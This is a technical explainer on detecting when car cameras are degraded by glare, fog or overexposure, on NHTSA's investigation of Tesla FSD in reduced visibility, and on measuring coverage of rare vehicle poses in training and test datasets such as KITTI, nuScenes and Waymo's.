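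How much raw data helps depends on how the network uses it. *ILLRAW* (2026) compares methods on AODRaw, a set of 7,785 real raw photographs that *FreqAdapt* (2026) describes as covering nine kinds of light and weather, including overexposure. A standard detector scored 18.4 when trained on processed photographs and 18.1 when trained directly on raw ones. RAW-Adapter and RAOD, two methods that learn how to process raw data for the detector, raised the score on raw photographs by 1.8 and 3.0 points, respectively.

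Part of the reason is that detectors usually begin with networks trained on ordinary pictures. *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (2024), which introduced AODRaw, found that these networks transfer poorly to raw data. In its tests, RAOD improved results by 4.8 points in rain and 2.2 in fog, but only 0.9 in low light and 0.3 in normal conditions.

On overexposed images, *ILLRAW* reports average precision of 88.7 for RAW-Adapter, 88.5 for its own method and 88.1 for RAOD, differences too small to favour any of them. Its own method scored 3.8 points lower on dark exposures, so too much light harmed that method less than too little. These scores are far above those on AODRaw and evidently come from an easier test, so they do not measure the share of overexposed vehicles that a car would detect.

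Raw training data is also hard to obtain. *SimROD* (2025) names the shortage of examples, uneven pixel values and sensor noise as the main difficulties. Its method relies especially on the green channel, which carries the most detail but may saturate first on a sunlit white surface. *RAWDet-7* (2026) combines four existing collections but has only about 25,000 training images. Several raw collections concentrate on low light, but ROD, which *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) uses, contains 24-bit images taken with a Sony sensor by day and night.

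*ReRAW* (2025) reduces the shortage by converting labelled driving images into synthetic raw data for a particular sensor. Detectors trained on a mix of synthetic and real raw data did better than those trained first on ordinary images. But the conversion starts from processed images, so it can only estimate detail that the original camera clipped.

Another drawback of raw data is that it differs from sensor to sensor. *RAWild* (2026), which aims for a detector that works with any sensor, uses raw images from four cameras with bit depths from 10 to 24 and different colour-filter patterns. The researchers had to correct labels that did not line up with the objects in one camera's images. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier might have to do similar work before it could trust its old training data.

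Raw input cannot recover detail that the sensor never recorded, such as the edge between the trailer and the sky at the longer exposure. The same limit applies to the "photon counting" that Tesla claims its cameras do, because a full pixel cannot record any more light.

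## Detecting that the camera can no longer see

Even a good camera with well-chosen exposure settings will sometimes fail to capture the road clearly in glare, fog or dust. *Degradation detection* is software that checks whether the camera images are still good enough to drive by. It has to detect when glare could be hiding a truck, early enough for the driver or the car to react, but it doesn't have to find the truck itself.

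In its investigation of Tesla's FSD, NHTSA limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that the car cannot correct itself. Wipers can clear ordinary rain, headlights can light a dark road, and a change of exposure can compensate for some bright lights. Glare, fog and airborne dust may still obscure the camera's view despite these measures.

### What the software can measure

Manufacturers publish little about their degradation detectors. The simplest measure is the share of *saturated pixels*, but it is a crude guide when calculated over the whole frame. On the camera assumed earlier, a truck lying across the road 100 metres away covers about 175 by 37 pixels, or 0.5% of a 1,280 by 960 picture. Washing out the whole truck would raise the share by only half a percentage point, while a bright sky could saturate a third of the picture without hiding anything on the road. The measure is more useful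 if the software applies it only to the part of the picture that contains the lane ahead.

Dirt and condensation reduce sharpness. One common measure of sharpness takes each pixel in a row, adds the values on either side of it and subtracts twice its own value. Across a sharp edge (50, 50, 50, 200, 200, 200), this gives 150 and −150 at the edge and zero elsewhere. If dirt spreads the same edge over several pixels (50, 80, 110, 140, 170, 200), the largest results are 30 and −30. The software then squares the results and averages them, so the blurred edge scores 25 times lower than the sharp one. An empty road under a grey sky also scores low because it has few edges, so the software needs to compare the score with a reference, such as the score from the same camera a minute earlier.

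A *learned visibility score* comes from a network trained on images that people have labelled as clear or degraded. The network can respond to combinations that a simple formula would miss, such as a dust cloud lit from behind, but it may rate an image as clear when the image contains a kind of haze that was missing from its training data. The labels can also be misleading, because they record whether a picture looks hazy to a person, not whether the object detector would still find a car at 100 metres. In the tests with flashing emergency lights, detectors' confidence scores repeatedly dropped for a parked car that a person would have recognised easily.

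Disagreement between cameras is another sign. If the long-range camera tracks a car and the wide one detects nothing in the same place, one of them may be dirty or dazzled. But a low sun can dazzle every forward camera at once, and then all their outputs will show an empty road, with no disagreement to detect.

Finally, the software can look for *tracks that vanish*. If it has followed a car for ten seconds and the track ends 40 metres ahead, although the car has not turned off or passed behind something, the cameras have probably lost it. This measures the harm almost directly, but the warning comes only after the cameras have lost the car, and it cannot reveal a vehicle that the system never detected.

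All these measures can miss an unusual pose. An image of an overturned truck in good light may be sharp, well exposed and consistent across cameras. A degradation detector would correctly find nothing wrong with it, even if the object detector missed the truck.

### What the car can do next

The mildest response is to warn the driver. Suppose the software needs 1 second to confirm that the picture has degraded, and the driver needs another 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the warning and start braking. At 110 km/h the car covers 107 metres in that time. Adding the earlier braking distance of 78 metres (at 6 metres per second squared) gives 185 metres. In thick fog the driver can't see that far either, so at this speed even a prompt warning may not prevent a crash.

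The car can also *slow down*, so that it can stop within the distance at which its cameras still work. If that distance is D, the delay before braking is t and the deceleration is a, the highest safe speed v satisfies

v × t + v² ÷ (2a) = D

A system that can reliably detect vehicles only up to 50 metres away should drive no faster than 78 km/h, assuming a half-second delay and the same braking as before. At 30 metres, the limit is 58 km/h. Slowing abruptly is also risky because the driver behind may not expect it.

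A driver-assistance system can *hand over* by switching itself off. This should be quick if the driver is watching the road, as they are supposed to be. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes an October 2026 crash in Fairfield, California, in which a Tesla entered a closed section of motorway and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD on. A yellow message on a screen would not have helped a sleeping driver, though nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was on or shown that poor visibility played a part.

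A driverless car has no driver to take over when its cameras become unreliable, so it may have to stop. A car stopped in a foggy motorway lane is a hazard, but pulling onto the shoulder requires those same cameras.

The right response also depends on how long the problem lasts. When a car leaves a tunnel, the picture may recover within a second, before a driver could read a warning. Designers may therefore make the software wait before it reacts, but the car keeps moving during the wait and may need that distance for braking.

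NHTSA has asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it first comes into view, how long passes between recognition and any alert, and how long after the alert the system switches off. It has also asked whether the car brakes or steers at that point, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

### Why most alarms may be false

Degraded images are rare, and this makes a seemingly accurate detector raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 minute of driving in 500 is truly degraded. The detector catches 95% of those minutes, but it also flags 1% of the good ones. The share of flagged minutes that are real, known as *precision*, is

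precision = (0.002 × 0.95) ÷ (0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.01) = 0.0019 ÷ 0.01188 ≈ 0.16

About 16% of the flagged minutes are real alarms. The driver gets a false alarm roughly every 100 minutes and a real one about every nine hours.

One remedy is to raise the threshold so that the software flags only minutes with stronger signs of degradation. The table shows what this could do over 100,000 minutes of driving, 200 of them degraded. It assumes that the detector's scores for good and degraded minutes follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to produce the rates above.

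| Threshold | Real alarms | Missed minutes | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 190 | 10 | 998 | 16% |
| Medium | 162 | 38 | 100 | 62% |
| High | 120 | 80 | 10 | 92% |

Moving from the low to the high threshold removes 99% of the false alarms, but the detector then misses eight times as many degraded minutes.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a missed warning does than a false one. Moving from low to medium removes 898 false alarms and adds 28 misses, which reduces total harm if a miss is less than about 32 times as harmful as a false alarm. Moving from medium to high removes only another 90 false alarms and adds 42 misses, which reduces total harm only if a miss is at most about twice as harmful. That assumption is hard to defend when a false alarm means a needless chime and a miss can end in a crash.

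Designers may still be tempted to raise the threshold, because drivers notice false alarms and complain about them. Most missed warnings go unnoticed, since there is usually nothing in the road while the camera is degraded. A team that judges its work by complaints will therefore see a higher threshold as an improvement.

There is also a reasonable safety argument for raising the threshold at least to the medium level. Drivers who learn that five out of six alarms are false may stop reacting to them. If drivers respond to half of the alarms at the low threshold, they respond to 95 degraded minutes, compared with 146 if they respond to 90% of the alarms at the medium threshold.

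Designers can soften the trade-off by using more than one threshold. A weak sign of degradation might make the car leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, while only a strong one would sound an alarm. The software can also account for conditions that make degradation more likely. If 1 minute in 20 is degraded when the car is heading towards a low sun, the original detector's precision in those conditions is 83% instead of 16%.

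### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

The best-documented dispute about a degradation detector concerns Tesla's FSD. Tesla introduced the detector through a software update when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD in poor visibility hit and killed a pedestrian. The car was a 2021 Model Y, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

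NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists this crash and three others in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine incidents, one of them fatal. NHTSA is also examining six more incidents that may be related.

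NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the first stage, reports that in the crashes reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings with the same failures, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The summary does not give separate numbers for missing and late alerts.

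Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" 3 of the 9 incidents if the cars had been running it at the time. Even in those three, an earlier alert might have come too late to prevent the crash. NHTSA does not explain why the update would have made no difference in the other six. The new version might also have failed to recognise the conditions, or the driver might still have had too little time to react.

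In the notice that opened the second stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA extended its concern to the updated detector. At that point the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

There may have been more than these nine incidents. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing FSD crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. This could happen, for example, if a company searches its records for crashes in which the car registered poor visibility, because it would miss those in which the degradation detector failed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) included crashes in which the car had detected poor visibility or consumers had alleged it. The July 2026 letter adds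 crashes in which later assessments identified poor visibility, which should help to find those that the detector missed.

#### Concerns and established defects

NHTSA has not concluded that these cars have a safety defect. It writes that the data "raise concerns" and refers throughout to an "alleged defect". Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* goes further, reporting that the agency "found" that the system fails to warn drivers.

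The evidence supports the narrower claim that in a small number of crashes, alerts were missing or late, and that in some of these the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead. NHTSA based this on its own review of records that came largely from Tesla, which had a strong incentive to point out mistakes in the review. But nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles cannot show how often the detector fails. That would require the number of miles driven in glare, fog and dust, and the number of those miles on which the system gave a timely warning. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility.

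### Photon counting, failsafes and a document about radar

According to NHTSA, Tesla said during an April 2025 earnings call that it had developed a breakthrough, "direct photon-counting", that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The phrase probably means that the network receives raw sensor readings. Raw readings cannot restore an edge between saturated pixels or undo the effect of fog or dust, which scatter light before it reaches the lens.

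NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description of the feature, including how much it reduces glare. It also asked which hardware and FSD versions have the feature, what tests Tesla has run in poor visibility, and whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash. Finally, it asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke, and glare or direct sunlight. These distances would test the claim about photon counting more directly, because if it eliminates the effect of glare, the distances in clear conditions and in glare should be nearly the same.

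The letter also names two degradation detectors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". Both are apparently learned classifiers, since NHTSA asks for the sizes of their training, validation and test sets, the number of examples of fog, glare and dust, and the dates when Tesla expanded the data. The agency also asks for ten randomly chosen examples of each condition that triggers the detectors.

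For each detector, NHTSA also requests the threshold and the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, correct silences and misses. If half of the images in a test set are degraded, a detector that catches 95% of them and flags 1% of the good ones has a precision of 99%, meaning that 99% of its alarms are correct. If 1 minute in 500 is degraded on the road, the same detector's precision is 16%. The error rates can be calculated from the four counts, but the number of false alarms a driver would get also depends on how common degradation is.

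In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. A softer alert makes false alarms less annoying without changing the threshold, but a driver looking away from the screen could miss it. Tesla's reasons are not public and may have had nothing to do with false alarms.

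NHTSA is also asking Tesla whether 15 public statements match what FSD can do. In one of them, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on X that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

NHTSA's most publicized request is for the emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company submitted during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detector and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

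The document is not public, and its title alone is poor evidence that Tesla's engineers knew they needed radar. But radar could plausibly help a car detect when its cameras cannot see well, because it works in glare and copes much better than a camera with fog and dust. If radar tracks a vehicle ahead that the cameras do not, the software has independent evidence that the cameras have failed. A camera-only car has to judge the quality of its images mainly from the images themselves. NHTSA has also asked for any tests in poor visibility from before and after the change in 2021, which could show how much the loss of radar mattered.

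### Tesla's answers so far

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026. A week earlier, the company asked for more time on eight of them, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. The eight include the requests about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the crash records and the efforts to reduce false detections. Answers about the two Vision Failsafe detectors, the altered alert and the detection distances were still due on 12 August.

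Both dates have passed, but no answer from Tesla, later finding or recall in this investigation appears to be public. Digital Trends still described the investigation as under way in October 2026.

Much of the material may never become public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers confidential "in perpetuity". It argued that competitors could use them to improve their own vehicles and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later answer has no public version because Tesla's request covered all of it. The company made similar requests in December 2025, for data on 22 reported incidents, and in March 2026, for data on another eight.

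An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall (Electrek, 2026). The agency typically finishes one within 18 months, which here would be by about September 2027.

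## Measuring what the training and test data cover

A detector may miss overturned or overexposed trucks because its training data contained almost none, and it may have passed its tests because the test set contained almost none either. Checking this requires counting such examples in both sets. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar counts for fog, glare and dust. Unusual poses and overexposed vehicles are harder to count because few datasets record either.

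Overall recall barely changes when a detector misses rare vehicles, and the change can be smaller than random variation. In a test set of 1,000,000 vehicles, missing all 100 that are overturned lowers overall recall by 0.01 percentage points. At a recall of about 98%, chance typically shifts the result for a test set of this size by 0.014 points.

Separate recall figures require *slices*, subsets of the data that share a property, such as all vehicles lying on their side.

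### Sorting vehicles into cells

The developer first chooses the conditions that might matter and divides each into a few ranges. For the failures in the earlier crashes, a reasonable choice would be:

| Condition | Ranges | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Yaw | 8, each 45 degrees wide | 3D label |
| Roll | 4: on its wheels, left side, right side, roof | Usually a person looking at the image |
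| Vehicle type | 5: car, van, rigid truck, articulated truck, bus | Class label |
| Distance | 4: under 30 m, 30–60 m, 60–100 m, over 100 m | Lidar or 3D label |
| Sun angle | 3: near the camera's line of sight, elsewhere in the sky, below the horizon | Time, location and heading of the car |
| Saturated pixels on the vehicle | 3: under 1%, 1–20%, over 20% | Raw frame |

Every vehicle in the data gets a value for each condition, which puts it in one of 5,760 cells (8 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 3). The developer counts the vehicles in each cell, separately for the training and test sets.

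A coverage count should include distinct vehicles as well as images. A camera recording 10 frames a second produces 100 images of an overturned truck in 10 seconds, but they all show the same truck on the same road in the same kind of light. If some of those images are in the training set and others are in the test set, the test mostly measures whether the network can recognize the same truck again.

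Washed-out vehicles are difficult to count because an annotator who works only from camera images can't draw a box around a trailer that has disappeared into a white sky. The trailer then counts as neither detected nor missed, so measured recall is higher than true recall. To find such vehicles, a developer could use lidar. According to Waymo, the lidar and camera labels in its Open Dataset are independent of each other, so the developer could search for vehicles that have a lidar label but no camera label. Many will be hidden from the camera behind other objects, but the rest are good candidates for overexposure.

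### Why combinations run out

A million vehicles spread evenly over 5,760 cells would put about 174 in each. Real traffic is nothing like even. Suppose 1 vehicle in 10,000 is overturned and 1 in 200 is overexposed, and that the two are independent. The share with both is

1/10,000 × 1/200 = 1/2,000,000

so a million examples contain 0.5 such vehicles on average. There is about a 61% chance that they contain none. To expect 50, a developer would need 100 million vehicles, before dividing them by type, distance or yaw.

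The two conditions may not be independent, so an estimate that assumes they are could be too high or too low. If rollovers are more common in rain, fewer overturned vehicles will be in bright sunlight. But a truck on its side turns its large, often white roof towards traffic, which may make overexposure more likely. Even if overturned vehicles were four times as likely as others to be overexposed, a million examples would contain only two vehicles that were both overturned and overexposed.

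*Combinatorial coverage* is a way to measure such gaps without expecting every cell to be full. It comes from software testing, where a failure usually depends on only a few conditions at once. Instead of requiring every full combination of conditions, testers check every pair of values, or every group of three. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) gives the definition for a dataset:

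t-way coverage = combinations of t values that occur in the data ÷ all valid combinations of t values

For a small example, take three conditions with two values each and a training set of four images:

| Image | Roll | Exposure | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upright | Normal | Car |
| 2 | Upright | Normal | Truck |
| 3 | Upright | Overexposed | Car |
| 4 | On its side | Normal | Car |

All six single values occur in the images, so one-way coverage is 100%. The images contain 9 of the 12 possible pairs, so two-way coverage is 75%. The missing pairs are an overexposed vehicle on its side, a truck on its side and an overexposed truck. A truck like the one in Taiwan, if it was overexposed, would combine all three. A developer who checked separately for trucks, vehicles on their sides and overexposed vehicles would not have found these gaps.

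Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, adapted the measure to compare two datasets:

set difference coverage = combinations in the test set that are absent from the training set ÷ combinations in the test set

A result of 0 means the training set contains every combination in the test set, and 1 means it contains none. If the test set in the example has a normally exposed upright car and an overexposed truck on its side, it contains six pairs. Three are missing from the training set, so the result is 0.5.

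The six conditions in the first table produce 295 possible pairs of values and 1,677 possible groups of three, far fewer than the 5,760 full cells. Covering every pair or group of three is therefore much easier than covering every cell, but also less informative. About 40 well-chosen images could cover all 295 pairs, but they would not be an adequate training set. The developer should therefore report how many vehicles contain each pair, not just whether it occurs. A dataset can also contain every pair within a group of three without containing the group itself. For example, overturned trucks in normal light, overturned cars in bright light and upright trucks in bright light cover all the pairs in an overturned truck in bright light.

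#### Evidence that coverage predicts errors

Richard Kuhn and colleagues developed much of this method at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST recommends it partly because an older measure does not work for neural networks. Software testers often measure *structural coverage*, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. A network runs nearly the same code for every image, so a single photograph of an empty road could produce a high score. NIST says measuring the inputs may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate.

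*Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn and colleagues, describes two datasets of aircraft in satellite images, one with 21,151 images and the other with 10,849. A model trained on the larger set was less accurate on the smaller one, but a model trained on the smaller set did just as well on the larger one. The researchers write that set difference coverage could have predicted this. The smaller set evidently contained combinations that the larger one lacked, despite having about half as many images.

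This example illustrates well that a dataset's size is a poor substitute for its coverage, but it is one case, explained after the result was known. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a finding by Lanus and colleagues that a dataset with greater coverage led to a better model. The title of *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) implies that coverage measures predict error imperfectly without metric learning. In a 2021 draft paper, NIST called the measures research tools and left it to later work to determine which are useful for assurance. None of these results shows how well coverage predicts a driving detector's recall for overturned trucks.

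### Comparing recall between slices

Counting examples only shows where a detector lacks them. To measure how well it performs, the developer still has to run it on each slice of the test set, and the results are imprecise for rare slices.

Suppose the test set has 50 overturned trucks and the detector finds 45. Recall is 90%, but another 50 trucks might well have given a different result. One standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the measured recall, n is the number of trucks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

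(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 50, this gives (0.938 ± 0.092) ÷ 1.077, or about 79% to 96%. If the developer requires a recall of 95%, the test can't establish whether the detector meets it. Narrowing the interval to about 3 points either way would take nearly 400 overturned trucks. If 1 in 10,000 vehicles is an overturned truck, finding that many would mean searching through about four million vehicles.

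The formula assumes 50 independent trucks, so the interval is too narrow if several images show the same one.

Developers also need to match slices in distance, yaw and exposure before comparing them. Traffic usually moves slowly past an overturned truck, so many of the available images may show it from 20 metres away. A recall of 90% on such images is weak evidence of recall at 100 metres.

#### When the chosen conditions are the wrong ones

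Even when a cell contains plenty of vehicles, the network may have a weakness there, because it may depend on something the developer did not think to record. Suppose most photographs of overturned trucks were taken after the police arrived and so also show traffic cones and flashing lights. The network might learn to rely on the cones and lights, and then miss a truck that has only just rolled over, as in Taiwan, where the car arrived minutes after the rollover.

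Suppose 40 of the 50 test trucks had cones around them, and the detector found all 40 but only 5 of the other 10. Overall recall is still 45 out of 50. Recall for the trucks without cones is 50%, with an interval of about 24% to 76%, while the interval for the trucks with cones starts at 91%. Splitting the slice by one more property reveals a serious problem that the six original conditions could not show. However, there are endless properties to try, and each split leaves fewer trucks in each group.

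### Searching for gaps without labels

Two other methods use the network's *features* instead of a list of conditions. Features are the numbers a network computes from an image before its final decision. A network may compute several hundred for each object, and objects it treats as similar tend to have similar features.

**Nearest-neighbour density** measures how many similar examples the training set contains. For each test object, the software calculates the distance to every training object (the square root of the summed squared differences between their features) and records, for example, the tenth smallest. If that distance is typically 0.2 for upright trucks but 0.9 for a particular overturned one, the overturned truck lies in a sparse region, and the network was trained on few examples like it. The method can find such gaps without roll labels, even if nobody knew that roll mattered.

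Density can be misleading when the network confuses the truck with something common. If it responds to a white roof much as it responds to a concrete wall, the roof will have many close neighbours, all of them walls, and the software will report good coverage. A washed-out trailer may likewise be placed among patches of bright sky. Using features from a second network trained on different data reduces this risk, but the second network may confuse the same things. An object can also be far from its neighbours for harmless reasons, such as an unusual advertisement on its side.

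**Automatic slice discovery** looks for groups of errors by clustering the labelled objects in a test set according to their features, then calculating recall for each cluster. Suppose overall recall is 97%, but one cluster of 120 vehicles has a recall of 55%. A person looks at the images and finds that most show pale trucks under a low sun. The developer can then name the slice, collect more examples of it and track it in later versions.

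If the software examines 1,000 clusters of 50 vehicles each, and the true recall in every cluster is 97%, about four clusters will still show a recall of 88% or less by chance. A cluster with low recall therefore needs to be tested on new data. A cluster may also mix several causes of error, or fit no description that a person would recognise.

Slice discovery can't find a weakness if the test set has no examples of it, and it will probably overlook one with only two or three. If the data contain no overturned trucks, for example, there are no errors on them to cluster. Density is more useful in that case because a developer can compute it for objects in unlabelled road recordings and ask people to review the most isolated ones. However, a person or a detector must first locate each object. If developers rely on a detector that draws no box around the truck, they will still miss it.

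### What the labels in public datasets record

Developers outside the car companies mostly rely on public datasets. Three of the best known are KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, and two of these have no way to record that a vehicle is lying on its side.

KITTI gives each object a 3D box with a position, a size and a yaw angle. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, states that "the other two angles are assumed to be close to zero". *THE KITTI VISION BENCHMARK SUITE*, by Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, describes the label as a rotation "in bird's eye view". The label files for KITTI's object detection benchmark have two angle fields, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.kitti* shows. One is the vehicle's yaw and the other is the angle from which the camera views it, so neither records roll. The two angles differ when a vehicle is off to one side. For example,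 a car in the next lane may point straight ahead while the camera sees part of its side.

The Waymo Open Dataset has the same limitation. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019) defines its 3D label as an "upright bounding box" with a heading angle, and Waymo's documentation confirms that the boxes have zero pitch and roll. The separate camera labels are rectangles with no rotation. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the annotators gave every recognisable vehicle the single class "vehicle", so the labels don't record vehicle type either.

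nuScenes uses a more flexible format. Weights & Biases' *The nuScenes Dataset* reproduces its specification, in which each box has a *quaternion*, four numbers (w, x, y, z) that can describe any rotation in three dimensions. A truck on its side could therefore have a correct label. That doesn't show that the annotators ever used the format this way, but anyone with the data can check by calculating how far each box leans from the vertical:

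tilt = arccos(1 − 2(x² + y²))

A box rotated only in yaw has quaternion components x = y = 0 and a tilt of 0 degrees. For a truck with a roll of 90 degrees, x² + y² = 0.5, so the tilt is 90 degrees. If no vehicle in the dataset has a tilt of more than a few degrees, either the recording cars encountered no overturned vehicles or the annotators drew upright boxes around the ones they did encounter.

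The word "pose" in dataset descriptions can cause confusion. *Camera-Radar Perception for Autonomous Vehicles and ADAS* (2023) lists pose among the attributes in nuScenes and in nuImages, a companion set of 93,000 labelled images. In nuImages, pose applies to pedestrians, while vehicles have an activity attribute. nuImages also records flashing hazard lights, which could help a developer build a data slice for that condition.

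When a dataset records only yaw, the dimensions of the boxes may still help identify some overturned vehicles. A truck 2.5 metres wide and 3.8 metres high becomes 3.8 metres wide and 2.5 metres high when it lies on its side, so an unusually wide, low truck box is worth checking. This method fails for a vehicle on its roof, whose dimensions do not change, and works poorly for cars, whose width and height are fairly close.

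#### Published figures on orientation and light

Geiger and colleagues published a histogram of car orientations in KITTI, in eight ranges of 45 degrees. It covers only yaw and omits trucks. The ranges are also awkward for studying crossing traffic, because a vehicle at exactly 90 degrees lies on the border between two of them, and both extend to vehicles nearly 45 degrees away from crossing. A developer interested in cases like the Florida trailers would need to recount the labels with a range centred on 90 degrees.

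KITTI is an even poorer guide to overexposure. Its recordings come from five days in September and October 2011, all in daytime around Karlsruhe, Germany. The images have 8 bits per colour, so they don't preserve the sensor's original readings. Geiger and colleagues also cropped out the sky, so the dataset can hardly show a white trailer blending into it. They listed night, tunnels, fog and rain as conditions they hoped to add.

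KITTI stores the time, position and heading for each frame, so one can calculate where the sun was. That would show how often the camera pointed towards a low sun, but not which vehicles were overexposed as a result.

*nuScenes* (2019) claims to be the first dataset with several kinds of sensor to include night and rain. The "night" and "rain" labels are useful, but they describe whole scenes, so they do not identify a single truck whose roof is overexposed on a clear day. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025) says that academic papers had never documented some details of how the dataset was created, which suggests that users have had to trust it without fully knowing how it was made.

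### Collections of rare cases

Researchers have also built datasets of unusual scenes. These contain many more unusual cases than ordinary recordings do, but they don't necessarily include vehicles in unusual poses or overexposed objects.

CODA has 1,500 scenes that Li and colleagues selected from KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, a set of about a million scenes from China. It labels 5,937 objects in 34 classes. To qualify, an object had to block the car's path or be about to block it, and either belong to an uncommon class or be an unusual example of a common one. More than 90% of the objects belong to uncommon classes, and most are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment. About 75% of the scenes have clear weather, and 9% are at night.

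The introduction to the CODA paper mentions an overturned truck as something a detector might miss, but CODA has no separate class for one. The method used to search ONCE could have removed such trucks. It used lidar to find solid objects, then discarded any that mostly overlapped with regions that another network had labelled as background, including walls, buildings and sky. If that network labelled a truck's roof as a wall, or a washed-out trailer as sky, the search would have discarded a case that CODA was meant to collect. The search also discarded objects that a detector had recognised as common ones. People then checked the scenes that remained.

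The best result on CODA in 2022 was an average recall of 12.8%, from the detector RetinaNet, compared with 40.4% on the dataset it was trained on. The score averages recall over increasingly strict requirements for how well the box must fit, so it does not mean that RetinaNet missed 87% of the objects. At the most lenient requirement, an overlap of 0.5, it found 23.2%. The result for common classes, which combines vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, is probably the most relevant to unusual vehicles. The best detector found 63% of these objects at the same overlap. These detectors are now old, and the ONCE scenes were harder partly because the selection had removed objects that one detector could already recognise.

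Waymo's newer dataset, *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on driving decisions. It contains 4,021 short recordings from eight cameras, sorted into 11 groups such as construction, cut-ins, special vehicles and debris. There is no group specifically for overturned vehicles or glare, so an overturned truck might appear under special vehicles, debris, hand-picked scenes or "others".

The published labels give each recording's group and, for the validation set, experts' scores for three possible paths the car could take. They do not include boxes around objects, so calculating recall for overturned trucks would require adding labels. Researchers can still use the scores to test whether a system would choose a safe path around an obstacle, which matters more than whether it identifies the obstacle correctly. The images are compressed JPEGs, so researchers cannot tell from them whether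 the sensor itself was saturated. Waymo also anonymized the cities, which makes it harder to work out the position of the sun.

Waymo's selection has a weakness similar to CODA's. Waymo searched its logs using vision-language models and rules based on automatic labels, including those from 3D detection and tracking. If the detector missed a vehicle, a rule that depended on that detection would not have selected the scene, though a person might still have chosen it or a sudden manoeuvre might have flagged it.

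*HERMES* (2026) adds descriptions of rare situations to the training and validation recordings. These descriptions could make it easier to search for an overturned truck, but they don't replace a bounding box and a roll angle.

### The long tail

Xu and colleagues also measured how rare such scenes are. Their automatic search reduced 6,391,012 miles of driving to 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then kept about 30% of those, or roughly one in every 3,000 miles driven.

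At one mile in 3,000, a large fleet encounters unusual events fairly often, but there are very many kinds of event, and most kinds are extremely rare. This pattern is called the *long tail*. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the classes in CODA, which they compare to Zipf's law. Under that law, the second most common kind occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If 10,000 kinds of rare event followed this law, the 100 most common would account for 53% of all rare events. A developer who collected enough data on those 100 would still need data on the other 9,900 kinds to cover the remaining 47%.

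The long tail of rare cases is often used to argue that collecting more data can never be enough. The strength of this argument depends on what counts as a separate kind of case. A person might count an overturned white truck, an overturned yellow truck and an overturned van as three kinds, but a network that had learned what vehicles look like on their side might handle all three. AlexNet did poorly on new objects even after training on unusual poses of similar ones, which suggests that such generalisation does not come automatically. The long tail also does not justify neglecting overturned trucks, because they are a known kind of event with a known appearance, and developers can look for them deliberately.

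### What ISO 21448 requires of developers

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", is the main international standard on failures of this sort. It covers systems that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, such as those that cannot perceive their surroundings correctly (ISO, 2022). It applies to emergency braking and to all levels of automation from simple driver assistance upwards.

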